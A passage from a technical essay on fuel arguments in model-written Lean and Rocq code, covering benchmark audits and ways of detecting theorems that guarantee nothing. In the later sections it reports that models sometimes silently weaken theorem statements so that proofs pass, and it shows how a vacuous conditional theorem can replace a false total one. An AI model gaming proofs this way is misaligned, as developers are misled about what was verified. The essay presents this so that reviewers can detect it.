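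The evidence is better for nine of the 89 problems. They belong to a test set of 300 problems for which agents wrote full correctness proofs, and Lean checked the proofs. Each theorem states that the implementation's output is correct for every valid input, with no condition about fuel. Lean accepted all nine proofs, so the fuel was sufficient for every valid input.

The result shows that fuel in model-written code is not usually a mistake, but nine cases are too few to show that mistakes are rare. If 28% of implementations that use fuel had too little, nine chosen at random would all have enough about 5% of the time, and about 22 of the other 80 would run out on some valid input. Those 80 have no correctness proofs because Wang and colleagues proved correctness only for the test set.

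The nine may also be better than the rest. An expert reviewed all 300 problems before the proofs and corrected the errors found. Termination that depends on fuel counted as an error, so an implementation with too little fuel could have been repaired at that stage.

The input limits stated in LeetCode problems make it easier to supply enough fuel. In one AuxSpec problem, for example, the list has at most 100,000 items. A constant amount of fuel can then be enough for every valid input, just as 10 units are enough for `gcd_f` when b is at most a and a is below 144. A function in a general-purpose library has no such limits, so a constant that is safe in AuxSpec might fail there.

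### Proof attempts in the CLEVER audit

CLEVER, the Lean benchmark whose specifications were discussed earlier, requires a correctness proof for every implementation. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested how well current agents do on it and whether its specifications are right. They ran Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI, and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in OpenHands on all 161 problems.

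Each system wrote a specification, proved it equivalent to the benchmark's own, wrote an implementation and proved the implementation correct. A fresh copy of the agent handled each task, so the copy that attempted the proof had not chosen the fuel. At the end of a task, the agent reported success, failure or an issue. It reported an issue if it believed the task was impossible, and it had to support that claim with an argument or a counterexample. Sosso and colleagues traced each issue reported in the correctness proofs to the specification, the implementation or a fixed part of the benchmark.

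Most CLEVER problems ask for a plain value and their specifications require that value to be correct, so insufficient fuel would appear as a fault in the implementation. Suppose an agent writes fib4 with 10 units of fuel and returns 0 when they run out. On 13 it gives 742 instead of 744, because the chain of calls that goes down by 1 each time runs out of fuel just before it reaches the base case fib4(2) = 2. No test up to 12 would reveal this, but a proof for every n can't succeed, and an agent that works out why it is stuck has a counterexample to report. If the function returned `None` instead and the theorem covered only `Some` results, the proof would succeed without revealing that the function fails on 13.

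When such a proof succeeds for an implementation that uses fuel, it also shows that the fuel is enough for every input on which the specification requires a particular answer. The three systems proved their implementations correct for between 67.9% and 92.3% of the problems with a sound specification.

The qualification about sound specifications matters because the audit found arguable errors in the specifications of 80 of the 161 problems, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. The benchmark's specifications also tended to demand too little, for instance by leaving the result open for inputs outside the intended range. If a specification leaves the result open for an input by mistake, a function can run out of fuel on that input and still pass. Checking that two specifications are equivalent does not catch a mistake that both contain. Sosso and colleagues note that two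 specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent, so an agent can pass this part of the benchmark with a useless specification.

The results also weaken a practical argument for conditional theorems, namely that total correctness takes too much work to prove. In the original evaluation, no system completed all four steps for more than one of the 161 problems, while the best result in the audit was 59 by the same criterion. These functions are small, and a proof about a large program may still be too difficult. But for code of this size, a developer can reasonably ask an agent for a theorem that requires the function to return an answer.

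### Rocq code and proofs written by models

The AuxSpec rates do not carry over to Rocq. When a function is not structurally recursive, Lean tries to prove termination automatically, while Rocq's `Fixpoint` command rejects the function. A model writing Rocq therefore probably meets more termination errors and more often has reason to add fuel. Many Rocq developments also involve interpreters and compilers, where some programs run forever and fuel may be the natural choice. These differences suggest a higher rate in Rocq, but none of the following studies measures it.

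In some studies of models and Rocq, the models could not choose whether to use fuel. Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025), in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*, asked models to prove existing theorems from two projects. People had already written the definitions and theorem statements, so the models could not add fuel to a function or make a theorem conditional on the function returning `Some`.

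In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), models wrote Rocq definitions, but only for specifications. The paper's framework, Coins, uses all 164 HumanEval problems and discards specifications that do not compile. For each remaining specification, a model has to prove that it accepts every known correct output, about 756 per problem on average. The specification fails if the model can also prove that it accepts any of ten wrong outputs. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote passing specifications for 46 problems, and the weakest, DeepSeek-V3.1, for two.

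Fuel can cause trouble in a specification as well as in an implementation. Here are two invented specifications of fib4 that use the fuelled function from above:

```
Definition spec_a (n out : nat) : Prop :=
  fib4_run n = Some out.

Definition spec_b (n out : nat) : Prop :=
  forall y, fib4_run n = Some y -> out = y.
```

`spec_a` and `spec_b` agree for inputs up to 12. At 13, `fib4_run` returns `None`, so `spec_a` accepts no output and `spec_b` accepts every output. A test with the correct answer for 13 would keep `spec_a` from passing. A test with a wrong answer for 13 would expose `spec_b`, because the model could prove that `spec_b` accepts that answer. If no test goes above 12, both specifications pass.

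A model can avoid the problem by defining the sequence, like the rules for Imp, as an inductive relation, which needs no termination argument. Yang and colleagues compare relations with recursive functions as styles of specification. Their scores measure whether a specification gives the right verdict on the tests, not how many specifications use fuel.

Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, had an agent write a larger program, an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V processors. The agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and Rocq 9.0.1. In under 30 minutes, without human help, it wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, including proofs, and extracted 2,848 lines of C++ from them. The interpreter passed 265 tests written by a model. It also ran for 12 hours on 98.2 million automatically generated inputs without crashing or hanging.

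The central function in this interpreter needs no fuel. With a slight change of layout, its type is:

```
step : state -> instr -> state
```

`step` executes one instruction and returns the new machine state. It has no recursive call and always returns a state, so theorems about it do not depend on a `Some` result. A function that ran a whole RISC-V program would need fuel or a similar device in Rocq, like the interpreters described earlier. In C++, that function can be an ordinary loop around `step`, which the proofs do not cover.

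Some theorems about `step` are weak for another reason. They state that the machine keeps its 32 registers, that register 0 stays zero, and that most instructions leave the control registers unchanged. A `step` that returned its input unchanged would satisfy all of them, much as a function that always returns `None` satisfies a conditional theorem. Fang and Xiong also list theorems about what individual instructions must do. For example, the jump instruction JALR must store the return address and set the program counter to the target address, so a jump that did nothing would fail that theorem.

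The Rocq evidence closest to the earlier sections is a proof about CertiRocq, a verified compiler for functional programs, which Paraskevopoulou describes in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The proof covers a pass that translates programs into A-normal form, a simpler language inside the compiler. Paraskevopoulou had tried to write this proof by hand and given up. An agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, wrote about 7,800 lines in roughly four days, following her published proof about a similar pass. She pointed it to the next part to prove and explained the reasoning when it got stuck, but wrote none of the proof code herself.

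She later had models extend the proof to show that the pass preserves non-terminating behaviour, which she calls a stronger property. Like the clocked compiler proofs described earlier, the extended proof rules out a compiler that makes an endless program stop. The models succeeded, though "not without frustration and limitations". The post does not mention fuel, so it gives no evidence of how often the models used it.

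It does describe a habit that could produce empty theorems. Models sometimes "silently weaken theorem statements to make them easier to prove". With fuel, one small edit is enough. Let `fib4_rel n y` mean that y is the number at position n in the fib4 sequence, and compare these statements:

```
forall n, exists y, fib4_run n = Some y /\ fib4_rel n y

forall n y, fib4_run n = Some y -> fib4_rel n y
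```

The first statement is false, because `fib4_run 13` is `None`. An agent that fails to prove it could raise the fuel to `S n` and prove that this is enough for every n. It could also replace the first statement with the second, which is already true with 10 units of fuel and needs no proof that the fuel is enough. Rocq accepts the file after either repair, so a developer who checks only that it compiles would not notice that after the second repair the function still returns `None` from 13 onwards.

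## Ways to detect a fuel theorem that says nothing

A developer can't find an empty theorem by compiling the file or by looking for unfinished proofs. This five-line file passes both checks:

```
Definition never (n x : nat) : option nat := None.
Theorem never_doubles :
  forall n x y, never n x = Some y -> y = 2 * x.
Proof. intros n x y H. discriminate H. Qed.
Print Assumptions never_doubles.
```

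Rocq accepts the theorem, the proof contains no `Admitted`, and the last line prints "Closed under the global context". According to the *Commands* chapter of Coq's reference manual, `Print Assumptions` displays the axioms, parameters and variables that a theorem depends on, and this message means there are none. The condition `never n x = Some y` is part of the theorem's statement, so the command does not list it or check whether it can ever hold.

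An assumption can also drop off the list. Inside a Rocq section, a developer can assume that a function always returns an answer:

```
Section Wrapper.
Variable run : nat -> option nat.
Hypothesis run_total : forall x, run x <> None.

Lemma run_answers : forall x, exists y, run x = Some y.
Proof.
  intros x. destruct (run x) as [y |] eqn:E.
  - exists y. reflexivity.
  - destruct (run_total x E).
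Qed.
End Wrapper.
```

Before the `End` line, `Print Assumptions run_answers` lists `run_total`. After it, Rocq has turned `run_total` into a hypothesis of the lemma, and the command prints the same message as for `never_doubles`. The lemma still looks like an unconditional adequacy lemma in the source file, but `About run_answers` shows the full statement.

`Print Assumptions` helps check an adequacy lemma. In the unsolved Software Foundations file, for example, running it on the equivalence theorem for Imp would list the admitted lemma `ceval__ceval_step`.

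### Evaluated examples

The cheapest way to rule out a function that always returns `None` is to prove its result on one input by running it. Here `gcd_ten` is a wrapper that passes 10 units of fuel:

```
Definition gcd_ten (a b : nat) : option nat := gcd_f 10 a b.

Example gcd_48_18 : gcd_ten 48 18 = Some 6.
Proof. reflexivity. Qed.
```

If `gcd_ten` always returned `None`, the example's proof by `reflexivity` would fail and the file would not compile. `Compute gcd_ten 48 18` gives less protection, because it would print `None` and let the build continue. The example should call the wrapper, `gcd_ten`, because an example about `gcd_f 10 48 18` would still pass if someone changed the wrapper's fuel to 0.

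One example does not show that the fuel is enough for other inputs, and `gcd_ten` still returns `None` on (144, 89). A developer can evaluate many inputs at once:

```
From Stdlib Require Import List.

Definition answered (r : option nat) : bool :=
  match r with Some _ => true | None => false end.

Example small_pairs :
  forallb (fun a =>
    forallb (fun b => answered (gcd_ten a b)) (seq 0 (S a)))
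  (seq 0 144) = true.
Proof. vm_compute. reflexivity. Qed.
```

`seq 0 144` is the list from 0 to 143, so this covers all 10,440 pairs with b at most a and a at most 143. The proof succeeds. With 145 in place of 144, the range includes (144, 89) and the proof fails.

`small_pairs` is an adequacy lemma for a bounded domain. If the real domain is small, such as the 65,536 pairs of bytes, evaluating the function on every input is enough. For a larger domain, the best examples are the inputs that need the most fuel, such as consecutive Fibonacci numbers for gcd. Random choice is less reliable. Ten thousand uniform draws from the 10,585 pairs with `a` ≤ 144 would miss (144, 89) about 39% of the time, although checking every pair takes hardly any more work.

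### Random tests that discard None

QuickChick tests a conditional property by generating an input and evaluating the condition. If the condition is false, it discards the input and tries another. Software Foundations' *QCCore QuickChick* tests a function that inserts a number into a sorted list this way. The run passed 10,000 tests and discarded 17,325 inputs, so 63% of the generated inputs were unsorted and did not test the function.

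The inputs that QuickChick keeps can also be unrepresentative. In a second run, 8,966 of the 10,000 lists it kept had at most two elements. It generated 3,653 lists of length seven and discarded all but one. It generated no lists longer than seven, so a function that ran out of fuel only on those would have passed with no discards.

When the condition is that a function returned `Some`, the discards are the inputs on which it returned `None`. Take the Imp loop that adds 2 to Y for each unit in X, and let `doubled x` run it from X = x with 500 units of fuel and return the final Y. The fuel is enough up to X = 498. There are three ways to write the test:

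```
Definition no_error (x : nat) (r : option nat) : bool :=
  match r with Some y => y =? 2 * x | None => true end.
```

Definition test_discard (x : nat) :=
  answered (doubled x) ==> no_error x (doubled x).

Definition test_pass (x : nat) :=
  no_error x (doubled x).

Definition test_fail (x : nat) :=
  answered (doubled x) && no_error x (doubled x).
```

If the generator picks X uniformly from 0 to 1,000, the function returns `None` on 502 of the 1,001 possible values. The expected results are:

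| Test | Treatment of `None` | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| `test_discard` | discards it | 10,000 passed, about 10,060 discards |
| `test_pass` | counts it as a pass | 10,000 passed, no discards, about 5,015 of them `None` |
| `test_fail` | counts it as a failure | fails after about two tests |

The first two tests report success for a function that fails on half its inputs. `test_pass` is worse because its output doesn't show the problem. `test_fail` is the right test for a function that should always return an answer. QuickChick can also shrink a failing input by trying smaller ones. Software Foundations suggests trying 0, half the number and the number minus one, which would reduce any failing X to 499 and reveal the exact limit.

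A function that always returns `None` would not pass `test_discard`, because QuickChick stops after too many discards. In the chapter's test of search trees, it stopped after 1,281 passes and 20,000 discards. With a limit of 20,000 discards, a function normally passes if it returns `None` on fewer than two thirds of the inputs.

Whether giving up counts as a failure depends on the software that runs the tests. QuickCheck, the Haskell tool that inspired QuickChick, has separate results for success and giving up in its source code, which is on Haskell's package archive, Hackage. But in a 2012 message to a Haskell mailing list, Simon reported that a popular test runner sometimes accepted "Gave up!" as a pass. His example was a property whose condition held only for the number 23.

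The usual remedy for discards, generating only inputs that satisfy the precondition, can hide a shortage of fuel. Software Foundations eliminates discards by generating only sorted lists instead of random ones, which is sensible because the insertion function is only meant for sorted lists. Doing the same for `test_discard` would restrict X to 498 or less and remove every input that exposes the fault. The generator should cover the function's intended domain, whatever the function returns. A generator that itself uses fuel is also risky because it may drop the deepest inputs, which often need the most fuel.

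`test_fail` is too strict for an interpreter, because some programs never end. If the interpreter has a separate out-of-fuel result, as in Iris, QuickChick's `collect` function can count timeouts apart from errors. If there are many timeouts, a second run with more fuel is needed. If many of the timeouts then become answers, the original fuel was too low.

### Replacing the function body with None

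Another way to test a theorem is to change the function it describes. The developer replaces the body with `None` and rebuilds the file:

```
Definition gcd_f (n a b : nat) : option nat := None.
```

One way to test a fuel theorem is to replace the function with one that always returns `None` and recompile the proof. If the proof still compiles, the theorem can't imply that the original function ever returns `Some`. The monotonicity proof `gcd_f_mono` given earlier compiles unchanged. The adequacy proof `gcd_f_enough` fails at `reflexivity`, which would have to prove that `None` equals `Some a`.

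Rocq stops at the first failed proof, so a developer has to replace that proof with `Admitted` to test the rest of the file. This can create false survivors. With `gcd_f_enough` admitted, the proof of total correctness, `gcd_f_total_at_bound`, compiles even though its statement is now false. `Print Assumptions gcd_f_total_at_bound` lists `gcd_f_enough`. A theorem counts as a survivor only if it does not depend on an admitted lemma.

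A failed proof can be misleading too, because a proof script may depend on details of the function and fail even though the theorem is still true. For example, when b is 0, a proof of `gcd_f_correct` may use `injection` to get a = y from `Some a = Some y`. After the replacement, the hypothesis is `None = Some y`, so `injection` fails, but `discriminate` would prove the theorem.

To avoid this problem, the developer can test the statement instead of the script. The statement becomes a property of an arbitrary function f, and the developer tries to prove it for a function that always returns `None`:

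```
Definition gcd_spec (f : nat -> nat -> nat -> option nat) : Prop :=
  forall n a b y, f n a b = Some y -> is_gcd a b y.
```

Example gcd_spec_none : gcd_spec (fun _ _ _ => None).
Proof.
  unfold gcd_spec. intros n a b y H. discriminate H.
Qed.
```

The proof succeeds, so `gcd_spec` never requires the function to return a result. For a total specification, the developer can prove that the always-`None` function does not satisfy it by choosing one input on which the specification requires a result. Either proof settles whether the specification requires any results, however the original scripts are written.

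Replacing the body detects only theorems that allow `None` everywhere. A theorem that guarantees an answer on (48, 18) would fail the rebuild, even though it doesn't guarantee one on (144, 89). To test the amount of fuel, the developer can restore the function, lower the fuel in the wrapper, for instance from `S b` to `b`, and rebuild to see which theorems about the wrapper still pass. The theorems that still pass do not establish that the original amount was enough.

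### Mutation analysis for Coq

Software testers use a more general version of this method, called mutation analysis, in which they make small changes to a program and see whether any tests fail. Celik, Palmskog and colleagues applied it to proofs in *Mutation Analysis for Coq* (2019). Their tool changes one definition at a time and rechecks every proof that the change could affect. The changed project, called a mutant, is "killed" if a proof fails or takes too long, and "live" if every proof still passes.

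The tool has 15 kinds of change, three of which would produce faults described earlier if they were applied to `gcd_f` or a wrapper for it that passes `S b`:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| copy the first case of a `match` into the second | `gcd_f` always returns `None` |
| replace a successor with zero | the wrapper passes no fuel |
| replace a successor with its argument | the wrapper passes b, one unit too few |

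If the file contained only conditional theorems, all three mutants could survive. `gcd_f_enough` would kill the first, and the `euclid` wrapper would kill the other two because its definition needs a proof that the fuel is enough.

Celik and colleagues tested 12 projects totaling about 226,000 lines. The tool made 5,219 mutants and killed 4,858. Another 24 were identical to the original code, which left 337 live. The share killed ranged from 76.88% in TLC, a general-purpose library, to 99.18% in a proof about Huffman coding.

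They examined 74 of the live mutants. In 33 cases the existing lemmas did not cover part of a definition, and in 30 there was no lemma about the definition. The other 11 were equivalent to the original. One gap was in Flocq, a library for floating-point arithmetic, where every proof still passed after the tool swapped the two outcomes of adding infinities. The paper does not give separate results for functions with fuel, so it does not show how often this method finds empty fuel theorems.

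Celik and colleagues attribute the high kill rates partly to brittle proof scripts, which can fail after a harmless change, so the rates are not good evidence that the specifications were complete. A live mutant is more informative than a killed one. The tool also stops checking a mutant at the first failure. For a question about fuel, replacing the function body by hand is more useful because the developer can find out which theorems survive.

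Mutation analysis is also slow. The 12 projects took about nine minutes to check normally and about six and a half hours to analyze one mutant at a time. Running mutants in parallel on a six-core computer reduced this to about two hours. Replacing one function's body takes a single rebuild, plus the time to deal with broken proofs.

Jain, Palmskog and colleagues warn in *mCoq* that verification is only as good as its definitions and specifications. The release note for *mCoq 1.0*, a later version of the tool, describes reports that mark live and killed mutants in the source code. That version works with Coq 8.10, so it would probably need updating for Rocq 9. QuickChick also includes a mutation testing tool, according to its package page, *coq-quickchick* (Rocq, 2024). It checks mutants with random tests instead of proofs, so brittle proof scripts don't affect it, but it can miss faults on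 rare inputs.

### A checklist for reviewing the statements

A reviewer can often find the problem without running anything, by looking for a theorem that guarantees an answer. Rocq's `Search` command can restrict a search to conclusions:

```
Search gcd_f concl:ex.
Search gcd_f concl:(_ <> None).
```

The first command finds lemmas that conclude something exists, including `gcd_f_enough`. The second finds `gcd_f_some`. If both searches find nothing, the file probably has no adequacy lemma, though a developer might have stated one in another form, such as `answered (gcd_ten a b) = true`. Each match still has to be checked, because the first search also finds `exists r, f n x = r`, which is true of every function.

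The reviewer can then work through these questions, starting from the function that callers actually use:

1. How much fuel does the wrapper pass, and does that amount fall by more than one in any recursive call?
2. Which lemma guarantees `Some`, or excludes `None`, for that exact amount of fuel?
3. Do the lemma's hypotheses describe the input without mentioning the function's own success, and does a typical input satisfy them?
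4. Does `Print Assumptions` on that lemma show only axioms that the reviewer accepts?
5. What does each caller do with `None`?

A review of the `fib4_run` theorem, which an agent had weakened, would stop at the second question. The wrapper passes 10 units of fuel and no lemma guarantees an answer, so the reviewer would know to try inputs above 12.

For the third question, a short proof that one realistic input satisfies all the hypotheses is safer than reading them.

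### Model judges and adequacy proofs

A language model can review thousands of functions this way, as the judge in the AuxSpec project did. It only has to read the code, whereas the correctness proofs that Wang and colleagues obtained for 300 problems had a median length of about 160 lines. An adequacy proof alone can be much shorter, like `gcd_f_enough`, or much longer, like the one for JavaScript regular expressions.

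The judge takes little effort to use, but it raises false alarms. It rejected some functions whose fuel later turned out to be sufficient. A completed adequacy proof raises no false alarms and covers every input in its domain. A failed proof attempt is inconclusive, because the fuel may be sufficient and the proof just difficult.

Judges also miss errors. After the tests and judges had accepted all 3,037 problems, Wang and colleagues tried to prove that the two versions of each specification agreed, and found mistakes in 31. Those proofs concerned specifications rather than fuel, but they show that a judge's approval is weaker evidence than a proof. Even a proof that two versions agree can't catch an error they share. Experts who reviewed the 300 test problems found errors in 21, and nine of these were shared misunderstandings.

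A judge becomes more useful if it has to name an input on which the fuel runs out. Rocq can then confirm the accusation by computation:

```
Example fib4_short : fib4_run 13 = None.
Proof. reflexivity. Qed.
```

This avoids false alarms about running out of fuel when the input is small enough to evaluate, though someone still has to check that the input is valid. If the judge can't find such an input, the developer can try to prove adequacy for the most important functions.

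The right method depends on what the developer wants to claim:

| Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| The function returns an answer on some input | one evaluated example |
| It returns an answer on every input up to a small size | evaluation of all those inputs |
| It usually returns an answer on typical inputs | random tests that count `None` separately |
| This theorem does not require any answers | a proof of the same statement for a function that always returns `None` |
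| The wrapper returns an answer on every valid input | an adequacy lemma for the wrapper's fuel |
| An interpreter can finish every terminating program | an adequacy lemma based on a separate definition of the language |
| A large collection contains functions that need checking | a model judge or a search for fuel arguments |
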